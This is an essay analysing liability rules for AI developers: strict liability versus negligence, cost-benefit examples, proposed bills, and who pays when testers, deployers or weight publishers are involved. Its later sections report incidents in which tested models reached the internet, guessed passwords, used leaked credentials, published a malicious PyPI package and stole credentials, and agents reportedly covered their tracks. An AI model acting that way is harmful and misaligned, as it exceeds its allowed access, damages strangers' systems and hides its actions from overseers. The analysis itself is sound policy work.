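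The defence for capabilities failures has the same effect. A developer might skip its tests and advertise a security tool as able to catch every virus. If the tool then misses one that a competent analyst would also have missed, the developer could use the defence even against a claim under an existing consumer statute. TechNet called the two defences narrow and asked for more, including one for reasonable care. That defence would turn the bill back into a negligence rule, with the burden of proof on the developer. TechNet did not mention in its letter how much existing liability the defences would remove.

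A victim could try to avoid the defences by relying on another drafting error. The defences apply to a "covered model", a term that H8052 carries over from the 2025 bill but never defines. The victim would argue that no system is a covered model, and the developer would argue that every system is. Restoring the 2025 wording would be safer, since it limits both defences to strict liability and so allows a careless developer to be sued for ordinary negligence.

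## How each liability rule changes what a developer does

The defence that TechNet wants would make a developer's liability depend on how much care is reasonable. American lawyers often answer that question with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could prevent. In its modern form, the formula says that a defendant must take a precaution if

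B < (reduction in P) × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Juries rarely see the formula. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, simply asks them how a reasonably careful person would have acted. But the formula gives a developer a way to predict which precautions a sensible court would expect.

### Which precautions the developer takes

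Suppose a released model has a 2% chance each year of causing strangers $500 million of harm. The expected harm, meaning the chance multiplied by the loss, is $10 million a year. A safety test costing $2 million a year would lower the chance to 1% and cut the expected harm by $5 million a year. Because the test costs less than the expected harm it prevents, a developer that skips it is negligent.

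A further measure, such as round-the-clock human monitoring, would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected losses by another $2.5 million a year but cost $8 million, so a careful developer can leave it out.

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Test only | $2m | $5m | $7m |
| Test and further measure | $10m | $2.5m | $12.5m |

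Under strict liability the developer pays for both the precautions and the harm, so it tries to minimise the total. It also runs the test and leaves out the monitoring. Shavell derived the general result, which Alberini and Austin (1999) summarise in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*. A firm that spends e on care has a probability p(e) of causing an accident that costs D. Under strict liability it chooses e to minimise e + p(e) × D, which is also the total cost to society.

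If courts do the calculation correctly, both rules lead to the same precautions. The remaining expected loss of $5 million a year falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence. That figure reflects a 1% chance each year that strangers lose $500 million, for which they would have no claim under negligence.

### Whether to release the model at all

Shavell distinguishes care (how safely somebody does something) from the level of activity (how much of it they do). Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the scenery is nicer. He drives carefully, but every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. Few judges would let a jury find him negligent for taking the detour. Under strict liability he would pay for any accident on the way, so he would take the scenic route only if the view was worth more to him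 than the added risk.

Releasing a model is a similar choice. Suppose the model in the example earns its developer $3 million a year after the cost of the test. Under negligence, the developer releases the model and keeps the $3 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $5 million a year in damages, so it would lose $2 million a year and does not release the model. If nobody else benefits from the model, strict liability gives the better result, because the release would cost strangers more than the developer would earn.

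Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's view that negligence law cannot reach this decision, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining danger can itself be careless. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who said that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence; developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

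He is right that a court could call a release negligent, but Lance concerned a drug that nobody should take. The model in the example is a much closer case. To find its release negligent, a jury would need decent estimates of the developer's profit, the remaining danger and the benefits to everyone else. Courts will probably find reckless releases negligent but miss many others whose risks outweigh their benefits.

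### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Suppose the same release also brings other people $4 million a year in benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Outside researchers might learn from the model, for example, or free users might get good medical information. Society gains $7 million and loses $5 million, so the release is worth making. Under strict liability, the developer still won't make it, because it would gain only $3 million and pay $5 million in damages.

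Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that the developer bears all the costs of its activity but collects only part of the benefits. He expects the problem to be especially serious for foundation models because, like the internet, they have many uses.

Negligence allows both releases in the example and strict liability stops both, so neither rule distinguishes between them. The better rule depends on whether the benefits that developers cannot collect are usually large enough to make up for the harm that remains after reasonable care. In the example, those benefits must be worth more than $2 million a year, but nobody has a reliable figure for frontier AI.

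Ramakrishnan illustrates the objection with two cases of misuse. In one, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a model makes it much easier to send large numbers of emails, and a criminal uses it to spread malware. A general rule of strict liability would make both developers pay just for releasing something useful. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

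These cases are convincing arguments against a rule that covers every harm to which a model contributes, but weak ones against the 2025 bills in Rhode Island and New York. Those bills judge the model's own conduct by a human standard and excuse the developer if the user intended it, and in these cases the tutor gave a coding lesson and the mailer sent the emails its user wanted.

Strict liability could also change how a model answers ordinary questions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses the answer to hurt themselves, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. It might also prefer to sell to companies rather than the public, since some members of the public will be mentally ill. Negligence creates less of this pressure because the developer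 pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan accepts that some pressure remains, since courts make mistakes and even a successful defence costs money.

### Subsidies and narrower rules

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true if the developer collects the benefits, but not in the example with the extra $4 million. For such cases, he would have the government reward the benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. Under strict liability, a subsidy of just over $2 million a year would make the beneficial release profitable, while the developer of the harmful one would get no subsidy and would still withhold it. Shavell also favours combining strict liability with subsidies.

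Weil adds that excusing developers from paying for harm is a badly targeted subsidy. The subsidy equals the harm that other people bear, so the developers of the most dangerous models receive the most. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), he compares AI to steel and electricity, whose producers should pay for their pollution even though everybody needs their products.

Ramakrishnan answers that no government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also points out that a subsidy for releasing a model does not change what the developer trains it to refuse. Suppose a user asks for code that has both innocent and criminal uses. Answering earns the developer one cent, is worth another 50 cents to the user, and creates five cents of expected harm to strangers. Under strict liability, the developer is four cents better off if the model refuses, regardless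 of the size of the subsidy, but society is 46 cents worse off.

This is a good reply to the case for a general subsidy, though it matters less when the people who benefit are paying customers. A user who gains 50 cents from an answer would pay six cents for it, which would cover the expected harm. The developer cannot raise its price this way when the benefits go to people who use a free version or never use the model.

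Lawmakers could also limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that a court could draw the boundary. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is presumably covered, but he asks how a court should treat one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. These three models differ mainly in how much risk they create, which courts can already consider under negligence law. He adds that once powerful hacking models are common, publishing another one might help defenders more than attackers. The ARCH model bill avoids part of this problem because its strict liability depends largely on the size of the harm, which is easier to measure than the danger of an ability.

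### When courts do not know what reasonable care is

The example so far assumes that the court knows the cost and effect of every precaution. Weil thinks courts will struggle to determine these for frontier models, and that strict liability is easier to apply because it does not require them to do so.

Suppose the court underestimates the value of the $2 million test and decides that a reasonable developer could skip it. Under negligence, the developer saves $2 million a year by skipping it, while the expected harm to strangers rises by $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer runs the test whatever the court thinks, because skipping it would add $5 million to the damages the developer expects to pay.

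A court can also require too much care. If it requires both the test and the monitoring, the developer can spend $10 million a year and avoid liability, or run only the test and pay for any harm, at an expected cost of $7 million. It will choose the cheaper option. Alberini and Austin credit the economist Tom Tietenberg with the general point that a firm will ignore a standard of care that costs more to meet than strict liability would. If the standard is only slightly too demanding, the firm will meet it and spend too much on care.

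Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about the courts. When somebody sues a carmaker, judges and juries look at its policies, its decisions about what to sell and the accident rates of its cars. He thinks they can do the same for AI without understanding what happens inside a model, just as they judge human mistakes without understanding the brain. American courts have also dealt with complicated engineering evidence before.

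If the main problem is that the developer holds the evidence, a legislature could keep the negligence standard but make the developer prove that it was careful. Some critics of strict liability prefer this compromise. It works well when the developer has good records of a standard precaution. It works less well when nobody knows which precautions are enough, because the developer could not prove its case and the rule would amount to strict liability. Strict liability would still leave some technical disputes, since the victim must show that the model caused the harm.

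### Incentives to invent better safety measures

Weil makes a related argument that strict liability would give developers a reason to keep looking for better precautions. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he discussed a bill, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, that would have made developers liable if they failed to take specified precautions. Weil objected that it would be extremely hard to prove a safety plan inadequate if nobody had yet thought of a better one.

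The example supports him. Suppose research could reduce the cost of the further measure from $8 million to $2 million a year. Under strict liability the developer would then adopt it, spending $2 million to save $2.5 million in damages, and the gain of $500,000 a year may justify the research. Under negligence the same discovery makes the developer worse off. The measure now costs less than the harm it prevents, so a court would require it, and the developer must spend another $2 million a year to avoid liability it did not previously face. Negligence law therefore gives the developer no reason to do the research, though concern for its reputation and customers may.

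A narrower form of strict liability, which applies only when a product malfunctions, could have the opposite effect and discourage safety measures. Geistfeld (2026) describes the problem in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. A conventional safety device that meets its specifications has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. AI safety measures usually have goals such as "filter harmful content", so every failure looks like a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because a developer that adds a filter also adds something that can malfunction. Adding a filter does not create this extra liability if the developer has to pay for the harm either way. A legislature that wants strict liability should therefore base it on the harm or the model's conduct, not on the failure of a safety measure.

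Negligence has the advantage of exposing how a company made its decisions, because victims have to investigate them. The resulting publicity can hurt the company more than the damages. Ramakrishnan cites the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. The family also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week. A family suing under strict liability could win compensation without such evidence, but would still have a reason to look for it. Ramakrishnan notes that claimants also seek this evidence because it can increase what they recover, especially through punitive damages, which courts award to punish or deter.

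### Fairness and smaller firms

Some people who worry about advanced AI still consider strict liability unfair. They argue that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave, so a developer that has done everything possible should not have to pay damages. They draw a comparison with indirect discrimination, where many legal systems let employers justify a practice before holding them liable for its effects.

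Somebody has to bear the $500 million loss, even if the developer was careful. I think the developer has the weaker complaint about bearing it, because it decided to release the model and profits from it, whereas the victim had no say. For smaller losses, the cost of proving negligence can also mean that a negligent developer isn't held liable in practice.

The same critics doubt that strict liability would stop companies from developing something as profitable as AI. Ramakrishnan worries that liability could deter too much. He thinks liability, including strict product liability, has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production, and cites research finding that the American vaccine market recovered after legislation protected manufacturers. Both could be right about different products. A company will keep selling its most profitable chatbot under almost any rule,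 but may drop a medical tool that earns little and could lead to large claims.

According to Weil, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil replies that strict liability contains no compliance rules that could differ between states, since the developer pays for the harm it causes. That addresses the cost of hiring lawyers in fifty states, but smaller developers would still face the risk of a very large claim. A large company can treat a 1% chance of a $500 million claim as a cost of $5 million a year, while a start-up might not survive the claim and might not find an insurer willing to cover it.

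New York's $100 million threshold for training costs would exempt most start-ups, so people harmed by their models would still have to prove negligence. An exemption makes sense if small developers build less dangerous models, but training costs are only a rough guide to danger. A small firm may also fear liability less than a large one, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

### Evidence from medical devices

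Research on medical devices offers some evidence of how liability affects innovation. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sharp rise in the liability risk facing American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected field with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Innovation in implants fell substantially, but patents in the suppliers' own field, polymers, did not fall significantly.

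The result matters for AI because developers also supply other businesses, so liability can discourage innovation by companies that nobody has sued. If a model developer had to pay for every accident involving a hospital's diagnostic tool, it might stop selling to hospitals. The developer could keep improving its models while the companies that build medical tools suffered.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) combines records of lawsuits with records of new product launches by leading medical device firms. After litigation over one kind of device, the firms that were sued and other firms selling that kind of device became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the firms' patenting did not slow. Litigation also appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices.

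Both studies measure what happens when a lawsuit arrives or the risk of one rises, which could happen under either strict liability or negligence. Neither study compares the two rules. A fall in new products is not necessarily a loss, because some of the missing products might have injured patients. Patients or their doctors also choose an implant, whereas a third party harmed by an AI system has no dealings with its developer. Still, the studies show that warnings that liability can reduce innovation deserve attention, particularly if the law makes developers liable for harm caused by what their business customers build.

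### Evidence from toxic releases

Chemical spills allow a more direct comparison of the two rules. Many American states have their own versions of Superfund, the 1980 federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites. Some of these laws make polluters strictly liable, while others require proof of negligence. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and forty had it in 1995. Alberini and Austin used these differences to study spills in all fifty states and the District of Columbia over those nine years.

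The study had no data on what firms spent on safety, and the records of how much they spilled had many gaps. So it counted the people injured in spills of hazardous substances at industrial sites, excluding transport accidents. The average was about 13 injuries per state per year, but the numbers varied enormously.

States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. In earlier work, Alberini and Austin had found more spills in the states that adopted it. To correct for this, they estimated how likely each state was to choose strict liability, using factors such as past spills, population density and education. They then used this estimate, in place of the state's actual law, to explain the number of injuries. Strict liability appeared to make spills less serious only after this correction. In the published version, Alberini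 and Austin (2002) report that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases.

I find this encouraging but not conclusive, because the result depends on the correction. The correction could be wrong if past spills affect later injuries other than through the law. For example, a state with old, badly built plants may keep having accidents whatever its legislature does.

The study suggests that firms take more care when they must pay for accidents regardless of fault. This finding is still relevant to AI because the study covers accidental releases of dangerous material from company premises, which resemble an AI model's escape more than a faulty product does. However, chemical companies already knew many ways to prevent spills, such as better tanks and closer monitoring. AI developers know much less about how to make a model safe, so the same incentive may achieve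 less or take longer to work. The state laws also mostly concerned government agencies' claims for cleanup costs, not lawsuits by injured strangers.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI. Researchers would have little to compare, since no American state has passed a strict liability law for AI developers. Even if a few states did, the method used for chemical spills would be hard to apply to AI. A factory is in one state, but a developer usually releases the same model in all of them, so a strict law in California could change how safe the model is in Texas. Europe's new product liability rules may eventually provide some evidence, but they cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

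The spill study also found that strict liability affected small firms differently. In states with strict liability, Alberini and Austin associate smaller firms with more pollution releases and suggest that these firms may have specialised in riskier work. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, but larger companies may have handed their most dangerous operations to these firms, which had fewer assets to lose.

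Alberini and Austin describe an extreme case from before Superfund. In 1973 Allied Chemical outsourced production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined the small company $3.8 million when it was worth $32. An AI developer could try something similar by paying a small outside firm to run its most dangerous tests. Strict liability would do little to prevent this if the law held only the testing firm responsible.

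## Who pays: developers, outside testers, deployers and publishers of weights

AI developers already hire outside firms to run some of their riskiest tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), partners can offer more varied scenarios than the company could build alone, and their assessments are independent. There is no sign that developers hire them to avoid liability, but when such a test harms a stranger, the two companies can blame each other. Harm from a released model can involve half a dozen companies.

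### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | How a third party could sue it today |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Training, built-in safeguards, the decision to release | Negligence; product liability once the model is on the market |
| Firm that fine-tunes | Changes to the model's abilities and safeguards | Negligence; product liability for its own version |
| Outside testing firm | The evaluation environment and the task | Negligence |
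| Cloud host | The machines and the power to cut a customer off | Negligence, mainly if it ignored a specific warning |
| Deployer | The agent's permissions and supervision | Negligence, including its employees' carelessness |
| User | The instructions | Negligence; deliberate wrongs such as hacking |

Suppose a warehouse company uses a purchasing agent that a software firm built by fine-tuning a large developer's model. An employee asks the agent when a delivery will arrive, and the agent guesses the password to the supplier's database and corrupts the data. The supplier has a decent claim against the warehouse company if nobody there supervised the agent, and against the software firm if its fine-tuning removed a safeguard. The developer may be liable if its own tests had shown the model guessing passwords. The cloud host only rented out the machines, so it probably owes nothing unless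 somebody had warned it about this agent.

Each of these claims depends on different evidence, and the supplier may have none of it when it decides whom to sue. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has argued that liability may ultimately rest with the developer or the user, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents*. He accepts that unexpected behaviour by an agent makes it harder to say which.

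### The Irregular tests

Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv, tests models' hacking abilities for the leading developers. During its tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August 2026. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts.

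Google confirmed on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. One company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to get in, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. For the other break-ins it used credentials from public repositories. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google as saying that Gemini stopped each time and that the companies suffered no harm. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked.

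Irregular, which built the environment, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was available unintentionally and that "human oversight" led it to pick a fictional company name that matched a real domain. The connection was already open, so the models did not have to break out, and Irregular denies that this was a "sandbox escape". The distinction makes little difference to a victim whose computers a model entered without permission.

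The companies disagree about how the connection came to be open. Meta attributes it to Irregular alone. Irregular says that Meta's case involved the same problem as Anthropic's. In July, Anthropic described that problem as both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and said that both firms could have checked the connection and monitored the tests better. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the problem to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment", which suggests one careless party rather than two.

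The number of incidents is also in dispute. Irregular says the problem came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argues in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several break-ins with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Each victim would have its own claim in court however the incidents are counted.

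### Negligence by the tester and by its client

A negligence claim against Irregular looks easier than Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI, because the models in Irregular's tests needed no unknown software flaw to reach the internet. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls cutting off internet access during tests one of the "basic control measures". Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, which comes close to admitting that reasonable care would have been enough and also weakens the argument for strict liability.

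Irregular can reply that some tests need internet access to be realistic. It also says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The rarity of the incidents may excuse slow detection, but it doesn't explain why nobody had checked the connection.

The matching name is harder to judge. Irregular mentions human oversight, that the real domain was not widely known, and that people keep registering new ones. Woodward told The Record that these are three different explanations. If Irregular overlooked a domain that an ordinary search would have found, it was probably careless. If somebody registered the domain after Irregular designed the test, its mistake was not checking again.

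Meta and Google would argue that American law does not usually make a client pay for an independent contractor's carelessness. But a client is liable for its own carelessness in choosing or instructing the contractor, and often for the contractor's carelessness in work that is dangerous without special precautions. Testing how well a model can hack is a good candidate for the second exception, especially with the model's safeguards off. Semafor, citing OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that developers deliberately switch safeguards off for these tests, though Meta and Google may not have done so. Rylands was held liable even though he had hired a contractor to build his reservoir.

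A claimant could use Anthropic's admission that it could have monitored its tests better to show what a reasonable developer does, though the admission does not bind other developers. Defendants might blame the victims. Irregular says that the domain it accidentally targeted lacked several common security practices. Most states reduce an award by the victim's share of the fault, so if a jury put 20% of the fault on a firm with a weak password, a $100,000 award would fall to $80,000. The economic loss rule could be a bigger problem for claimants, particularly the companies whose systems Gemini entered, if Google is right that Gemini did no harm.

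It is unclear whether any victim wants to sue. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when asked whether affected organisations were considering legal action. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined that November, names five AI developers as defendants, including Meta and Google. It does not name Irregular, and it seeks an injunction, not compensation.

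### Dividing the bill

Suppose a model wipes a stranger's database during an outside test, causing $10 million of recoverable loss. A jury finds both the tester (60% at fault) and the developer (40%) negligent. The tester can pay only $1 million.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer pays $4 million, the tester owes $6 million but pays only $1 million, and the victim is left $5 million short. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full $10 million from either defendant and would sensibly choose the developer. The developer could then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the tester's $6 million share, but it would get only $1 million back and bear the other $9 million.

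Channelling makes one party solely liable to the victim, regardless of who was at fault. Nuclear law channels liability to the operators of power stations. The table assumes that the party that pays has no contractual right to recover the money from the other.

| Rule | Developer pays | Tester pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $4m | $1m | $5m |
| Joint and several liability | $9m | $1m | $0 |
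| Channelling to the developer | $10m | $0 | $0 |
| Channelling to the tester | $0 | $1m | $9m |

Channelling all liability to the developer is simple for the victim, but it gives the tester less reason to secure its environment unless the developer requires this in their contract. Channelling it to the tester would reward a developer for handing dangerous work to a small firm. Joint and several liability avoids both problems when both companies are at fault. It does not help if the jury finds that the developer was careful, because the victim then has a claim only against the tester.

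States have different rules for dividing damages among negligent defendants. In California, they are jointly liable for economic losses such as repair bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Irregular raised $80 million in 2025, according to Griffin and Metz, so it could probably pay for an ordinary cleanup by itself, but it could not pay for a regional blackout.

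Strict liability for dangerous activities could apply to both Meta, which supplied a model able to hack, and Irregular, which ran it as the tester. The Rhode Island bills impose strict liability only on the developer. Under the 2026 text, Meta would avoid it if Irregular was the model's user and had caused the break-in by negligence. The victim would then have to recover from Irregular, the smaller company. Legislators who want the developer to pay should not let it use the negligence of a tester it chose as a defense.

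A contract between developer and tester can shift the loss again, because such contracts often cap what the tester owes the developer. In the example, a $500,000 cap could leave the developer with $9.5 million of the loss instead of $9 million. The cap would not reduce the victim's $10 million claim.

### What commercial terms do

Developers also use contracts to pass the risk to their customers. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes an Anthropic clause in which the user agrees to indemnify the company (cover its losses and legal costs) for claims connected with the user's access to its services. A clause that ConductAtlas attributes to Anthropic's API terms states that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended." ConductAtlas interprets the Claude.ai terms as making users fully responsible for what an agent does, but a court might disagree.

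According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that contractual limits on its liability may be insufficient or unenforceable when an agent acts autonomously.

None of these terms can take away a third party's claim, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a bakery's agent wipes the order system of the mill that supplies its flour, causing $200,000 of damage. The mill never accepted the developer's terms, so no liability cap or arbitration clause in them applies to it. If the mill sues the developer and wins, the developer must pay and can then demand the $200,000 from the bakery. If the bakery is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss.

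Indemnities still affect safety. A developer that can use them to pass every claim to solvent customers has little financial reason to prevent accidents, and those customers usually cannot inspect or retrain the model.

### Joint liability under the ARCH bill

Tsalidis's ARCH model bill combines joint liability with partial channelling. For harm above its catastrophe thresholds, the bill makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes anyone who trained the base model, substantially fine-tuned it or released the weights, unless their part was too remote. A developer that pays can claim contribution from the others according to how much each contributed to the model's abilities and the way it was deployed, and how close their actions were to the harm.

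Nobody else is liable under the bill. It exempts deployers, cloud hosts, users, universities and suppliers of evaluation tools, unless they are under common control with a developer in the chain. A developer therefore couldn't avoid liability under the bill by moving its tests to a subsidiary or an independent firm. Victims could still sue an exempt company under existing law, so a careless tester would remain liable for negligence.

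The exemptions also cover a small firm that fine-tunes a model but has never done a very large training run. If such a firm removes a model's safeguards and sells the model to saboteurs, the original developer is strictly liable and has no right under the bill to contribution from the firm. The developer would need a claim under some other law to recover money from the firm.

The bill overrides contract terms that limit liability or require arbitration. It also voids any clause that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill, so the developer could not shift that liability to a hospital or other business. Read literally, this provision would also void the developer's liability insurance, because the insurer is not a frontier developer and its policy is a promise to indemnify. That is presumably a mistake, and an exception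 for insurers would fix it.

### Publishers of weights

A separate rule makes developers that publish weights strictly liable, for five years after the release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or from any model derived from them.

The main argument for this rule is that a publisher cannot recall copies of the weights, so the decision to publish is its last real chance to prevent harm. People who remove safeguards and misuse the model may be impossible to find or unable to pay. If the publisher is not liable, victims may get nothing, and the publisher can ignore their losses when deciding whether to publish. Liability would give the publisher a reason to test the model with its safeguards removed, or to offer it only through an interface.

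But a publisher that gives its model away collects even less of the benefit than other developers do, which strengthens Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability. American courts may also struggle to collect from foreign publishers, such as the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used in its cleanup. The rule could therefore reduce the number of American open models without much reducing what criminals can download.

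The word "foreseeable" protects publishers less than it seems to. Everybody in the field knows that people remove safeguards, so a jury could find most familiar kinds of misuse foreseeable.

The case for the rule seems stronger for catastrophes, because somebody must bear an enormous loss and only the publisher could have kept the weights private. The five-year limit is harder to defend. A model that finds software flaws probably becomes less dangerous as defenders fix them, but instructions for making a pathogen remain usable. The limit may also have no effect, because the bill's general clause makes developers liable for catastrophic harm without that limit and does not exclude published models. A publisher sued after five years would argue that the special rule replaces the general one, and the bill should settle whether it does.

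### Several models, or a criminal user

Suppose a criminal uses one company's model to find a flaw in a water company's software and another company's model to write the attack. If he needed both, each model is a cause under the usual test, because the attack would have failed without it. If each model had instead launched its own attack, and either attack was enough to stop the pumps, the usual test would absurdly count neither as a cause, because the pumps would have stopped anyway. Courts have faced this problem when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone. They generally treat each fire as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the damage.

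A developer may argue that a criminal who used its model could have done the same damage with a rival's. Courts should be wary of this argument, because it gets stronger as dangerous models become more common, and no developer would have to pay if all of them could use it.

A developer can be liable even when a criminal chose to misuse its model. In negligence law, a defendant is usually still liable for harm caused by a crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a building manager leaves the master keys in the lobby and a burglar uses them. A developer that ignored repeated warnings about its model writing ransomware could be liable for the same reason. Under joint liability, it might have to pay for the whole loss, since the ransomware gang is unlikely to contribute.

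Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain in its tests, so it may be hard to tell which model did which damage. If the domain's owner can show which model copied which records, each developer is responsible for the damage its own model did. If the owner cannot, it might rely on Summers v. Tice (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's highest court made each hunter prove that his shot had not caused the injury. To use that rule, the owner would first have to show that every developer it sued had been negligent.

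### Finding out whose agent it was

Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one test, its Mythos 5 model used a free email address to open an account on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole.

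Without Anthropic's disclosure, that company would have had to trace the attack in stages. PyPI's records might have led to the email address, and the email provider's records to an internet address. The network or cloud provider behind that address might then have identified Irregular as the customer, and only Irregular's logs would show which model it was testing at the time. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order companies to hand over such records. English courts can order a company that was innocently involved in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. But each order takes time, and the search can fail if any of the companies has deleted the relevant log.

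Agents may also hide what they did. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* describes reports by METR and Redwood Research that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to cover their tracks. Even the tester can struggle to spot a real attack because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity that is part of the test, as Irregular explains.

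Identifiers would make it quicker to find the company behind an agent. A developer or cloud host could attach a code to the agent's internet traffic and record which company was running the agent. It should come from network equipment that the agent cannot alter, since an agent that can break into a server may also be able to remove the code. The host would have to reveal the customer's name only under a court order.

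Under European product law, if a victim cannot identify a responsible business in the EU, a distributor can become liable itself if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Legislators could adapt this rule for cloud hosts, which would give the hosts a reason to keep good records. The rule would not help against someone who runs published weights on a computer at home, where no host keeps a log and the owner can remove any identifier.

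## Harms larger than the developer can pay

Finding the company behind an agent does little for a victim if the company cannot pay. A defendant that cannot pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. Its victims do not receive full compensation, and it has too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. Other people bear the remaining $900 million. If a $300 million precaution would remove the risk, society would gain $700 million, but the developer would be $200 million worse off. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it makes claims easier to prove but doesn't help victims collect more than the developer owns.

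The developer also has no financial reason to limit a disaster that would ruin it anyway. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, additional harm doesn't affect its finances, as Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. An emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would spare other people an expected $800 million but save the developer nothing.

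Even the $100 billion figure is optimistic. Much of a technology company's value depends on investors' hopes of future profits, and a disaster could wipe out that value before any victim reached court.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI and the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its valuation had reached $1 billion in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). In its court papers, the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million (Mint, *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*).

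Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed the price of computing power and AI talent as well as its legal expenses.

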